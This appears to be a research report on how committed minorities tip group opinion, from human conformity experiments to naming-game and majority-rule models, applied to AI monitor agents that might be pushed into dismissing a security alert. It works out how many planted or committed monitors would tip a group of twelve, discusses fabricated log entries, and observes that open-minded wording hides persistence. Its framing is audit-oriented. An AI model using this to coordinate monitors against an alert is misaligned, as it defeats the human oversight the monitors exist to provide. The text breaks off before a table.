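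Evidence is also mixed on whether people scrutinize a minority's arguments more closely than a majority's. In four experiments in the 1980s, Diane Mackie found that people thought more about the majority's arguments, and that the resulting attitude change lasted at least a week. Martin and Hewstone later suggested that the answer depends on what the listener stands to lose. In their experiments, people examined a majority's message more closely when the proposal would hurt them personally, and a minority's more closely when it wouldn't.

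### One process or two

Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argued that majorities and minorities influence people in the same way and differ only in how much. In their social impact theory, the effect of other people on someone depends on the product of three things:

impact = f(strength × immediacy × number)

Strength covers status, power and ability. Immediacy is closeness in space or time. Number is how many people are pushing the same way, and each extra person adds less than the one before:

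impact = s × N^t, with t less than 1

Here s is the impact of a single person and N is the number of people.

Latané and Davis had tested the formula on 1,008 people at Ohio State University. Their questionnaires asked about local newspapers and already had up to twelve signatures under "Yes" or "No". One signature swayed 20% of the people who would otherwise have answered the other way, and the effect grew roughly as the cube root of the number of signatures. In another study, participants read one-word descriptions of a stranger from up to 24 acquaintances, then rated how much they would like the stranger. The effect grew as the square root of the number of descriptions. When some were positive and others negative, people seemed to subtract the smaller effect from the larger. Both studies were unpublished, but they may be the closest human parallel to AI agents, because the influence came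 entirely from written text.

Suppose that three monitors in a group of twelve are committed to dismissal, that t is one half, and that the two sides differ only in number. Each regular monitor weighs the other eight regular ones against the three. Under the formula, the pull towards the regular position is √8, or 2.83, and the pull towards dismissal is √3, or 1.73. The three still lose, although they have 61% of the eight's influence with only 38% of their numbers. To draw level, each committed monitor would need 1.6 times the impact of a regular one. The first few converts matter so much because they reduce the impact that each monitor favouring dismissal needs, to 1.3 times that of a regular one after one switch and 1.1 times after two.

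These multiples depend on the exponent. If impact rose in proportion to number, each committed monitor would need 2.7 times the impact of a regular one at the start. Bond, cited by Butera and colleagues, later found that curves like Latané and Wolf's generally fit the data no better than a straight line. *Majority rules* describes a further dispute over whether people follow a majority more or less than its share of the group would justify, and finds no decisive evidence either way. The shape of the response curve for people is therefore still an open question.

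The effect of the number of committed members has been harder to study. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott grouped six participants with one to four confederates, who called blue slides "blue-green". Three confederates had more influence than one or two, but four didn't differ significantly from any of the smaller numbers. As Latané and Wolf note, each participant who agreed aloud also made the minority larger for the others, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the minority's initial size.

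Immediacy matters in groups where members hear only some of the others. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment on social networks in which each group had seven minority members. When clustered, the minority members kept their opinions longer and moved the majority further towards their view. The same minority share can therefore have different effects depending on who reads whose answers, and the designer of an agent group usually decides that.

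### What 97 experiments found

*Minority Influence* (Wood, 1994) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 97 experiments. The experiments used three kinds of measure to test whether a source, meaning the person or group arguing for a position, had influenced participants. Participants gave their opinion on the issue in the source's presence, gave it privately, or answered a related question without realising that it was connected to the source's message. If the source had argued that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, the related question might be whether individuals are mainly to blame.

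Minorities had some influence on all three, but most on the indirect questions. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, describe the effects on direct questions as small to moderate. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct questions, both public and private, but the two did not differ on indirect questions. Minorities that seemed especially consistent had more influence, as Moscovici had predicted. But majorities also changed private opinions, contrary to his claim that they change only what people say in public.

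People resisted a minority on direct questions about as much when their answers were private as when they were public. Wood and colleagues infer that people don't want to think of themselves as siding with a deviant group. The resistance appeared mainly when the minority was an unusual social group, such as an international feminist organisation. When the experimenter described the minority only by its size, such as 18% of the population, direct and indirect influence were about equal. Three dissenting monitors out of twelve are closer to a minority described only by its size.

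Resisting a minority can also leave people less sure of their own view. Tormala, DeSensi and Petty told students that either 86% or 14% of their peers supported a new university policy. Students agreed with the policy less when support was low, but some also became less certain of their view. This happened when they thought they had resisted only because the other side was small, and considered that a bad reason. Those students were easier to persuade later. People who haven't changed their vote may therefore be less committed to it than before.

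Most of this research presented a message to individuals who never argued back. In *Minority Influence*, a review of the field, Prislin (2022) notes that groups that must reach a joint decision often do move openly towards the minority's position. But she concludes that minorities prevail only under narrow conditions, usually by making the majority doubt that it is right.

Ordinary disagreements in very small groups can look more favourable to minorities. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* reports that in 34.5% of trials, groups of three chose an answer that only one member had privately held, compared with 46.2% for an answer that two had held. In groups of four, answers held by one member and answers held by three each prevailed in roughly 24% of trials. These figures depend partly on how often each split occurred, so they aren't success rates. The lone members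 who prevailed were also ordinary participants, who may have won because they had good reason to be confident.

### When one correct member is enough

Latané and Wolf thought that a minority without special power converts people only when its position is "inherently and demonstrably more correct". Research on group problem-solving gives that idea a firmer basis. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis distinguished intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental tasks, such as choosing the best poster design, which depend on values or taste. Many tasks lie between the two.

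Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

- The members share a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information.
- Those who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when someone shows it to them.
- The member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to show it.

When a mathematical problem meets these conditions, one correct member can usually persuade everyone else. Researchers call this pattern "truth wins". The larger side normally prevails on matters of taste, because nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct.

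A member with the correct answer doesn't always persuade the group. On the Remote Associates Test, people look for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Anyone who hears the answer can see that it fits, so a group needs only one member who knows it. On a general test of mental ability, where answers are harder to prove, the same groups put strong pressure on a lone correct member to conform, and that member generally needed support from another.

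Groups seem to be better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four people working separately, all trying to find a hidden rule. The groups found correct rules about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, which suggests that one member who had the answer couldn't always convince the rest. But the groups did as well as the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already disproved.

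These results suggest that a committed minority will struggle to persuade others of a false claim they can check. On matters of taste, it is at a disadvantage because it is outnumbered. The danger is probably greatest on questions between these extremes, where regular members are already unsure and nobody can settle the answer. A fabricated log entry creates a different problem, because it makes a false claim look as if it has been demonstrated. Members who can't inspect the original log don't meet the third condition, so "truth wins" no longer protects them.

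### Consistent but not rigid

Consistency helps a minority only if others take it as a sign of conviction. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki let participants name more than one colour for each blue slide. Some confederates always said "green", while others said "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. The confederates who varied their answers with brightness seemed more confident and perceptive, and had more influence. They followed a consistent rule, which suggested that they were actually looking at the slides.

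Gabriel Mugny found something similar with political messages. He gave people texts from minority groups, such as environmentalists and opponents of the military, that took the same positions in different tones. In the rigid version, the group was "absolutely" in favour of extreme measures on every theme, while in the flexible one it was "rather" in favour of some. Readers judged the two equally consistent, but the flexible version generally had more influence on their stated opinions. On indirect measures of influence, the two usually did equally well. In a few studies, a rigid and apparently dogmatic minority drove people further from its position.

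A minority can also lose its influence when people have another explanation for its behaviour. Mugny ran a task like Asch's line test and told some participants that it involved optical illusions. The minority had no effect on these participants' public or private judgments, because they could assume that its members had fallen for an illusion. The majority became more persuasive, and now changed private judgments as well.

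However, silencing every persistent dissenter could make a group worse at finding correct answers. Nemeth and Wachtler asked groups of six to find a figure hidden inside more complicated ones. Participants copied a majority of four confederates more often than a minority of two, but those who heard the minority found more correct answers that no confederate had mentioned, even when the minority was wrong. A committed member can therefore help a group find correct answers while also pushing it towards a bad one.

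### Which conditions an AI agent meets

All of these experiments tested people, so applying their results to AI agents is inference. If its instructions or training fix its position, a committed agent can easily be consistent, giving the same answer in every round without tiring or fearing rejection. Several agents with the same instructions will also agree with one another, as Moscovici's confederates did.

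But the confederates were already perfectly consistent, and they got 8–10% "green" answers. An AI agent's main advantage over them is that it can keep going for longer, at little cost. The rate could be higher in AI groups when the evidence is less clear, since anyone could see that the slides were blue. Magistrali and Shani's committed monitors seemed to have a larger effect on a borderline alert, though the measures aren't directly comparable.

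It is less clear whether other agents treat persistence as a sign of conviction. A person who holds out against a group risks ridicule or exclusion, so others can reasonably assume they have a reason. An AI agent risks nothing, so its tenth repetition should carry no more weight than its first. However, language models learned from human writing, in which people who persist often do mean what they say, so they may give repetition too much weight. They may also react badly to rigid wording, as Mugny's readers did. If they do, a committed agent that sounds open-minded would be more dangerous than one that sounds dogmatic, and an auditor should check whether an agent's vote ever changes rather than judge it by its tone.

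The regular agents may also differ from people. If people resist minorities because they don't want to join a deviant group, agents without that reluctance might show a minority's influence directly in their votes. That would make the influence easier to detect, but the agents would also lack a reason people stay with the majority. But developers train many models to be agreeable, which could make regular agents defer to the majority even more than people do.

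Delayed influence depends on memory. In one study of attitudes to drugs, Tafani and colleagues could still detect a minority's private influence ten days later. An agent that starts every task afresh can't carry such a change forward, but one that keeps notes between tasks might, especially if it records a committed agent's argument as a fact without its source. If agents share those notes, the argument could reach agents that never interacted with the minority.

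## Estimating how large a minority must be to tip a group

Moscovici's two confederates got a few "green" answers from the four people beside them, but the effect didn't spread further. In a group that keeps interacting, everyone the minority wins over starts to influence the rest. If the minority gains converts faster than the majority wins them back, the whole group changes sides. According to critical-mass theory, this happens once the committed minority reaches a certain size, even if its members have no more power or money than anyone else.

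*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, reports estimates from 3.5% to 40% for the minority needed to tip a group. Much of this range comes from different assumptions about how members respond to one another. Three models make those assumptions explicit. In each, all regular members start with the same position, nobody has evidence that either position is better, and any member can meet any other. All shares below are of the whole group, including committed members.

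### The naming game: about 10%

The naming game is a model of how people come to use the same word for something. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used a version with two words, A and B. Each agent has a list that contains A, B or both. At each step a random speaker says a word from its list to a random listener, picking at random if it has both. Then one of two things happens:

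- If the listener already has the word, both agents delete the other word from their lists.
- If the listener doesn't have the word, it adds it.

Committed agents always say A and never change their lists. Everyone else starts with only B, so a regular agent usually has to hear A twice to convert. The first time, it adds A to its list. The second time, it deletes B, unless it has agreed with someone on B in between and deleted A. When committed agents are rare, a regular agent nearly always deletes A before hearing it again.

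To find the threshold, let p be the committed share and z the share of the group that still has B on its list, with or without A. Xie and colleagues wrote equations for how the shares change over time. When the shares stop changing and B survives, those equations reduce to

p = 2(1 − z)(z² + z − 1) / (1 + z)

The right-hand side is zero when everyone has B (z = 1). As z decreases, it rises to a maximum of 0.0979 when z is about 0.81, then falls. So if fewer than 9.79% of the group are committed, the group can settle with B still dominant. If more are committed, it cannot settle there and keeps moving until everyone uses A.

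A poll of the group would give little warning that it is near this point. Just below the threshold, 65% of members still have only B on their lists, 16% have both words, and only about 10% have converted to A, roughly as many as were committed to A from the start. Slightly more committed agents would eliminate the majority for B.

In a finite group, the committed agents always win eventually, because once everyone uses A, the group can never go back. How long this takes depends on whether the committed share is above or below the threshold. Below it, Xie and colleagues found that the average time grows exponentially with the size of the group, so a large group effectively never tips. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

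In a group of twelve AI agents, one committed agent is 8.3% of the group, just below the threshold, and two are 16.7%, well above it. But being below the threshold protects a large group because many members would all have to drift the same way by chance. With only eleven regular members, that isn't so unlikely, and a single committed agent might win after a moderate number of rounds.

### Majorities in groups of three: about 17%

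*The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) assumes that people discuss an issue in small groups. In each round, the population splits at random into new groups of three. Regular members adopt the majority view in their group, while "inflexible" members, called committed agents in this report, never change their view.

Let p be the share who support A at the start of a round, and a the share who are committed to A. Nobody is committed to B. A group of three ends the round in full agreement on A if at least two of its members support A, which has probability

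p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

A group has exactly one supporter of A with probability 3p(1 − p)². That supporter is committed with probability a/p and, if so, keeps supporting A, which preserves one-third of the group's votes for A. This adds 3p(1 − p)² × (a/p) × 1/3, or a(1 − p)². Support after the round is therefore

p' = 3p² − 2p³ + a(1 − p)²

Support stops changing when p' = p. One solution is p = 1, where everyone supports A. Dividing out the factor (1 − p) leaves 2p² − (1 + a)p + a = 0, which gives two more:

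p = [1 + a ± √(1 − 6a + a²)] / 4

The minority's support stalls at the lower solution and would have to exceed the higher one to win. As the committed fraction a increases, the two solutions move closer together, and they meet when 1 − 6a + a² = 0, which gives a = 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that fraction, the minority's support grows until everyone agrees.

Two committed monitors out of twelve are just under this threshold. Putting a = 1/6 into the formula gives levels of 25% and 33%, which are exactly three and four monitors. On average, the two would win over one colleague and stall there, but one more convert would take them to the edge of winning. That convert would raise support by eight percentage points, an increase that would practically never happen by chance in a population of millions but requires only one agent to change its mind in a group of twelve.

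A committed minority can also take many rounds to win. Galam and Jacobs describe a case where 20% of the population are committed to A and no one else supports it at first. Support rises from 20% to 23%, 25%, 27%, 29% and 30% in the first five rounds, and seems to be levelling off. It passes 50% only in round 15, then reaches 100% within six more. Support grows most slowly just where the two levels met and disappeared. An auditor who tested such a group for only five rounds would probably conclude that the minority had failed.

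The result also depends on how groups break ties, which can occur in groups of even size but not in groups of three. Without committed members, a position normally needs more than half of the initial support to win. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes how this changes if ties always go to the same side. The favoured side then needs less than half, and the other side needs correspondingly more. For groups of four in which every tie goes to A, the update becomes p' = 6p² − 8p³ + 3p⁴, and A wins from any initial support above 23%. If teams of four monitors dismiss an alert whenever they are evenly split, dismissal could spread from less than a quarter of the monitors, even with no committed agents.

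### Agents with memory: anywhere from 0% to 50%

The third model comes from *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which tested it on people. Agents again meet in pairs, one speaking and one listening. Each agent remembers the last M words it heard and, when it speaks, says the most common one. This is its best response, meaning the word most likely to match a partner's. Agents in the naming game follow a simpler rule and can convert after hearing a word twice.

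Centola and colleagues found the thresholds by simulation, and Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, later derived them exactly. Let C be the committed share and r the share of spoken words that are A. Once the group has settled, a regular agent's memory is like M independent draws, each of which is A with probability r. The agent says A if more than half of the draws are A, and half the time if there is a tie. Call the probability of this Φ(r). Then

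r = C + (1 − C) × Φ(r)

because committed agents always say A and the rest say it with probability Φ(r). If C is small, this equation has a solution in which r stays low, and the old convention survives. The threshold is the value of C at which that solution disappears.

The case M = 3 can be solved by hand. Here Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³, and rearranging gives C = n / (1 + n), where n = r(1 − 2r). n is largest at r = 1/4, where it equals 1/8, so the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. This is lower than Galam and Jacobs's 17.2%, although both models use a majority of three. In their model, a member's own opinion is one of the three votes, so the member changes opinion only if both of the others disagree. An agent with a memory of three can change its word after hearing A from only two of three speakers.

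Longer memories raise the threshold because a short sample can easily contain mostly A by chance, while a long one nearly always shows which word is more common. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the threshold is 24.2% for M = 12 and about 40% for M = 100. Wyse and Foxall put it at 31% for M = 25 and show that it approaches 50% as memory grows without limit. For M = 1, an agent repeats the last word it heard, and even the smallest committed minority eventually wins.

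For an AI agent, M might correspond to how much of the earlier discussion it can see. If so, an agent that reads the whole transcript would be harder to tip than one that receives only the last few messages. This is a guess, because a language model may give recent or repeated messages more weight than a simple count would. The equation works for any Φ, so an auditor could measure how real agents respond to their peers and use the measured response as Φ.

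When memories are short, seemingly minor details of a model can change the threshold a lot. With M = 2, an agent that remembers one A and one B is undecided, and in the standard model it says either word with equal probability. The threshold is then zero. Wyse and Foxall also tried a version in which an undecided agent switches fully to whichever word it hears next, and the threshold rose to between 7% and 8%. They nevertheless conclude that the rules of interaction have little effect and that the size of the minority matters most. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own comparison and with the differences between the three models.

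A minority below the threshold usually gains some support before it stalls. At most, it ends up with about 19% of the group in the naming game (not counting members with both words), 29% in Galam and Jacobs's model, and 32% with a memory of twelve. None of these shares would win a majority vote, but in a group of twelve, 29% to 32% is three or four votes, enough to block a decision that needs ten.

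### Centola's experiment

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed them a picture of a face. Both typed a name for it without seeing the other's answer. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Each then saw the partner's answer, but nobody knew how large the group was, who the partner was, or what other pairs had chosen.

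In every group, people soon settled on a single name. Confederates, who made up between 15% and 35% of a group, then all began entering the same alternative name and kept to it until the game ended. The researchers ran five trials, each with one group below the predicted threshold of 25% and another at or above it.

None of the five smaller minorities succeeded. On average, 6% of the regular members were using the new name at the end, and people who had tried it during the game went back to the old one. All five larger minorities succeeded. When the minority was 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% of the regular members adopted the new name, and when it was 31%, all of them did. One of the failed minorities was one person smaller than one that succeeded.

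This experiment is the best evidence that tipping points exist among people, since earlier support came from models and observation. It also counts against the naming game's 10%, at least in this setting, because minorities well above that size failed. But the exact threshold is less certain than the result suggests. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the data fit any threshold in between. For groups of about 24 people and games of about 45 rounds, the model itself predicts a blurred threshold between 20% and 30%. If the researchers had run the experiment again, the ten groups might not have split so neatly into failures and successes.

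The researchers set the memory length at 12 using data from their earlier experiments, so the 25% threshold was a genuine prediction. However, they describe 12 as a lower bound, and the model predicted about 80% of people's choices for any memory length above ten. This is because most people were repeating the name that nearly everyone used, which the model predicts whether memory is long or short. If the memory length had been 25, the predicted threshold would have been 31%, and the minorities of 25% to 27% should have failed. The outcome of the experiment is therefore better evidence of people's effective memory length than their individual choices are.

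Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal value. Other memory lengths would give other thresholds. Their participants also had a financial reason to match each other and no attachment to the name they started with, whereas people often care about established behaviour. In simulations with M = 12, the researchers varied how much regular members liked each option. When members valued the old convention twice as much as the new one, a committed minority had to be somewhat larger to overturn it. When they valued the new one twice as much, a minority of less than 10% was enough.

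People have nevertheless used the figure more widely. *Social tipping points are probably overrated* (Özden, 2024) describes tipping points as an idea that activists commonly invoke to keep morale high. Özden's scepticism seems right for whole societies, where, unlike in the experiment, nobody pays people to match a random stranger. Some groups of AI agents are closer to the experiment, such as Magistrali and Shani's monitors, whose prompt rewarded matching a partner. But even these agents have evidence to consider as well as each other's choices, and Centola's simulations suggest that this could raise or lower the threshold a lot. If an alert looks slightly more like a routine backup than a theft, agents already lean towards dismissing it, and fewer committed agents may be needed to tip the group that way.

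### Reluctant members and larger conversations

Letting agents sometimes fail to agree on a word they all know can lower the threshold in the naming game to a single agent, though it seems as if it should make a minority's task harder. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) let agents talk in groups rather than only in pairs. A speaker says a word to everyone else in its group. If all the listeners already have that word, there is a fixed probability that the group agrees on it and everyone deletes the other word. If the group doesn't agree, nobody deletes anything, and any listener without the word adds it.

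The simulation used records of face-to-face contact among 327 people at a French high school, who met in groups of two to five. When about 34% of possible agreements succeeded, one committed person, or 0.3% of the population, converted everybody in 95% of the runs. A single committed person failed to convert the group when agreements always succeeded, as in the original game.

Reluctance to settle helps the minority because the majority needs agreement to get rid of the new word, A. Members who agree on B delete A from their lists. If most attempts to agree fail, A stays on the lists, and more and more members have both words and use either at random. Regular members then no longer push strongly for B, while the committed person still says only A. But if members almost never settle on a word, both words survive indefinitely.

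The size of each conversation also matters. With 1% or 3% committed, the minority won over a narrower range of conditions in groups of five than in pairs, but the range widened again in groups of 40. Larger groups are less likely to contain only people who know the minority's word, but when they do agree on it, they convert many people at once. The minority does better under a looser rule that lets a group agree if just one listener knows the word. Under that rule, in conversations of three, a committed share of 8% could win even when agreements always succeeded.

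Iacopini and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single theoretical model, and they call for experiments to test it. The model's members also have no preference between the words and no reason to distrust someone who never varies. The results therefore don't establish that one committed agent can usually capture hundreds of others, but they do raise a doubt about some instructions that sound sensible. A prompt that tells agents to keep every explanation open may stop them from discarding a bad one, which would help a committed agent's position last longer.

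### Opposition and entrenchment

Committed members on the other side raise the threshold, but by less than one might expect. In *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011) ran the two-word naming game with some agents committed to A and others to B. They simulated a network of 200 agents in which B started as the majority opinion. With 10% of agents committed to each side, B was still dominant after 2,500 steps. When they raised A's committed share to 12.5%, the network switched to A within 250 steps.

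If no agents are committed to B, agents committed to A must make up 9.8% of the group to tip it. The more agents are committed to B, the smaller the lead A needs, until at √10 − 3, or 16.2%, of the group on each side, it needs no lead. If B's committed share is higher than that, there is no tipping point. Adding agents committed to A then raises its support gradually, and the side with more committed agents has the larger share of support.

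Galam and Jacobs found a similar pattern with groups of three. If 15% of the population is committed to B, the share committed to A must reach 20.5% to guarantee that A wins, compared with 17.2% when no one is committed to B. A smaller lead still helps, and with 17% against 15%, A wins if it starts with more than 47% support. If the two committed shares are equal and above 25%, the population ends up evenly split whatever its members thought at the start.

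People may also stay with a convention because the penalty for leaving it is too high. James Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 54 experimental societies of 20 people each, as VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes. Participants' preferences gradually changed, but they paid a penalty for failing to choose what most others chose. When the incentives put the threshold above 35%, the probability of tipping quickly fell to zero, because too few people were willing to go first. A high threshold offers less protection against planted agents, because an attacker who controls enough of them already has the critical mass that these groups failed to form.

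Members' preferences can also entrench a group's choice. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that it took a larger committed minority to make language models playing a naming game give up a name they favoured. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) extended the game to many words and found that the more varied the regular members' opinions are, the smaller the minority that can win them over. Agents that each have their own explanation for an alert may therefore be easier to win over than agents that already agree on one.

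The minority's members may also be less than fully committed. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports that naming-game thresholds range from 10% to 40% when members vary in commitment. The threshold for a minority of agents with fixed instructions is probably near the lower end of that range.

### When no threshold protects the group

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) questions whether a threshold is the right thing to look for. It simulated agents on grids and networks, where each regular agent followed the majority of its neighbours and committed agents could move by swapping places with a neighbour. In many of the set-ups, the whole population adopted the minority's convention if the simulation ran for long enough, so the paper turned to predicting how long this would take. More movement shortened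 the time the most, and longer memory lengthened it.

Their regular agents stayed in place, which gives the committed agents an advantage in the model. But a similar situation could arise if software reassigns a committed agent from team to team while the other members stay together. For such a system, it would make sense to estimate how many rounds a minority needs as well as how many members. *Hyper-cores promote localization and efficient seeding in higher-order processes* (2023) found that where the committed agents sit in a network also affects whether they win.

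Whether a tipping point exists depends on how members respond to disagreement. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) examines a model in which a member's chance of switching depends on the share of others who disagree with it, raised to a power q. If q is above 1, a few dissenters have less than proportional influence, and there is a critical size above which a minority always converts the whole group. If q is 1 or lower, there is no critical size.

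Latané and Wolf's theory, in which each extra person adds less influence than the one before, resembles a q below 1. The group then never reaches full agreement, but a small committed minority can still win a majority. If the chance of switching rises with the square root of the opposing share, a committed minority of 25% ends up with about 71% of the group on its side, and one of 5% ends up with slightly more than half. Support grows smoothly, so an auditor who watched only for a sudden change would miss the shift. Real groups with evidence in front of them probably resist much more than this, as the participants in Moscovici's blue-slide experiment did.

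The table lists the thresholds from lowest to highest. The second column converts each threshold to a number of members in a group of twelve, rounded up. Those numbers are probably too high for many real groups, because the formulas assume large populations and a small group can tip by chance with fewer committed members.

| Threshold | Committed members needed out of twelve | Assumptions | Source |
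|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Members repeat the last word they heard | Wyse and Foxall |
| 0.3% (one person in 327) | 1 | Conversations of two to five people; possible agreements succeed about a third of the time | Iacopini and colleagues |
| 9.8% | 2 | Naming game in pairs; agreements always succeed | Xie and colleagues |
| Under 10% | 2 | Memory of 12; regular members value the new convention twice as much as the old | Centola and colleagues |
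| 11.1% | 2 | Memory of 3 | Calculated from Wyse and Foxall's equation |
| At most 12.5% | 2, against 1 | Naming game; 10% committed to the old word | Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues |
| 17.2% | 3 | Majority rule in random groups of three | Galam and Jacobs |
| 20.5% | 3, against 2 | The same, with 15% committed to the other side | Galam and Jacobs |
| Between 21% and 25% | 3 | People paid to match a partner; ten groups of 20 to 30 | Centola and colleagues |
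| 24.2% | 3 | Memory of 12; no preference between conventions | Centola and colleagues |
| 31% | 4 | Memory of 25 | Wyse and Foxall |
| About 40% | 5 | Memory of 100 | Centola and colleagues |
| Approaches 50% | No minority is enough | Unlimited memory | Wyse and Foxall |

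## Measuring how AI agents respond to their peers

Three committed monitors out of twelve can tip the group in some of these models but not in others, largely because the models are based on different assumptions about how members respond to their peers. With AI agents, an auditor can measure this response instead of assuming it, by asking an agent the same question hundreds of times and changing only what its peers appear to think. Unlike a person, the agent won't remember the earlier trials.

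### How to measure a response curve

A response curve shows how likely an agent is to take a position for each number of peers who hold it. To measure one for the twelve monitors, an auditor could show a monitor a borderline alert along with the votes of eleven invented peers. None of the peers votes to dismiss in the first set of trials, one does in the second, and so on up to eleven. The auditor records how often the monitor votes to dismiss in each set. With 100 trials per set and a true rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

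Experimenters should randomise the peers' names and the order of their votes between trials, since a model might favour a particular name or the first vote listed. The rest of the prompt should match the one the group actually uses. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that putting names on the answers hardly affected GPT-5.1, but the model conformed much more when the prompt also mentioned a later evaluation.

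The auditor also needs trials without peers, to avoid mistaking convergence that would happen anyway for peer influence. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds, and measured each agent's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1 after every round. In groups running Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation of opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.16. It fell to 0.14 when the agents answered the same questions for 20 rounds without seeing each other.

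### Nine models and 100 pairs of opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured response curves for nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and a few were trivial, such as coffee against tea. Each agent saw a list of all the other agents, randomly named and ordered, with the opinion each one supported. It then replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The prompt contained no arguments and offered no reward for agreeing.

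Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the difference between their shares of support:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

If everyone supports A, m is 1. If the group is evenly split, it is 0, and if everyone supports B, it is −1. Nearly all the response curves fitted one formula for the probability that an agent chooses A:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity strength, β, sets how steeply the curve rises as more peers support A. The bias, h, is the agent's own lean, and is positive if the agent leans towards A. A bias of 0.1 has the same effect on the agent as 5% of the group switching from B to A.

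Suppose agents have no bias and 60% of the group supports A, so m is 0.2. With β = 2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow as agents update their opinions. With β = 0.8, it chooses A only 58% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1, and *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proves that unbiased agents following this formula can settle on a shared opinion only above it.

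It is less clear whether β depends on group size. De Marzo (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, reported that β falls as groups grow, and that agents can no longer coordinate beyond a certain size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes that limit to how well an agent perceives the split among its peers. But when De Marzo and colleagues tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while bias tended to shrink. Operators therefore can't rely on a group's large size to prevent conformity.

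### Groups that stay stuck against their own bias

If conformity is strong enough, a group can keep supporting B even though every regular member leans towards A. Each agent sees that nearly everyone supports B and goes along, which gives the next agent the same reason to do so.

A group has settled when its agents' responses reproduce the split they are responding to:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This equation has a stable solution on the side opposite to the bias only if β is above 1 and the bias, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

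h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, h_c is 0.266. An agent with a bias just below that would choose A 74% of the time if its peers were evenly split, yet a large group of such agents could stay on B for a very long time.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They plotted the other six models without giving percentages. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer such pairs because they followed the majority less closely.

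To test the formula, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side opposite their bias. The groups generally stayed there when the formula predicted they would, and returned to the side they leaned towards when it didn't. The response curves kept their shape under five wordings of the prompt, but β and h changed somewhat, which moved some pairs across the boundary, so an auditor can't assume that a curve measured with one prompt holds for another.

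De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group collectively misaligned, meaning only that the group's opinion is the opposite of what its members individually lean towards. A group of agents stuck on tea when they lean towards coffee would count. Whether being stuck does harm depends on the question and on whether the agents' own leaning was right.

### How many committed agents it takes

The same response curve gives the number of committed agents needed to tip a group. Suppose a group of regular agents has settled on A, and some agents committed to B then join. Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of regular ones, so the committed minority's share of the whole group is z / (1 + z).

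Regular agents respond to the split in the whole group, including the committed members. If m is now the split in the whole group, the average opinion of the regular agents is t = tanh[β(m + h)], while that of the committed agents is always −1. The group has settled when

m = (t − z) / (1 + z)

When z is small, this has a stable solution in which most members support A, and an unstable one with less support for A. As z increases, the two solutions move together and then vanish, as they did in Galam and Jacobs's model. They meet where both sides of the equation also have the same slope, which gives the critical ratio:

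z_c = β(1 − t²) − 1

Putting this back into the previous equation leaves one equation for t:

artanh(t) − 1 / (1 − t) = β(h − 1)

The equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it quickly. With β = 2 and no bias, the right-hand side is −2 and t is 0.6367. The critical ratio is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.6367²) − 1 = 0.189, or about one committed agent for every five regular ones. Committed agents then make up 16% of the group.

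A bias of 0.1 makes an agent choose one side 60% of the time when its peers are evenly split. If the regular agents have this bias towards A, the critical ratio rises by about half from its no-bias value, to 0.284, or 22% of all members. If the bias is towards B, the ratio falls by about two-fifths, to 0.109, or 10% of members. In a group of twelve, these thresholds correspond to three committed agents when the bias favours A, and two when it favours B or when there is no bias.

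The table gives the critical minority share for other values of β, calculated from the same equations:

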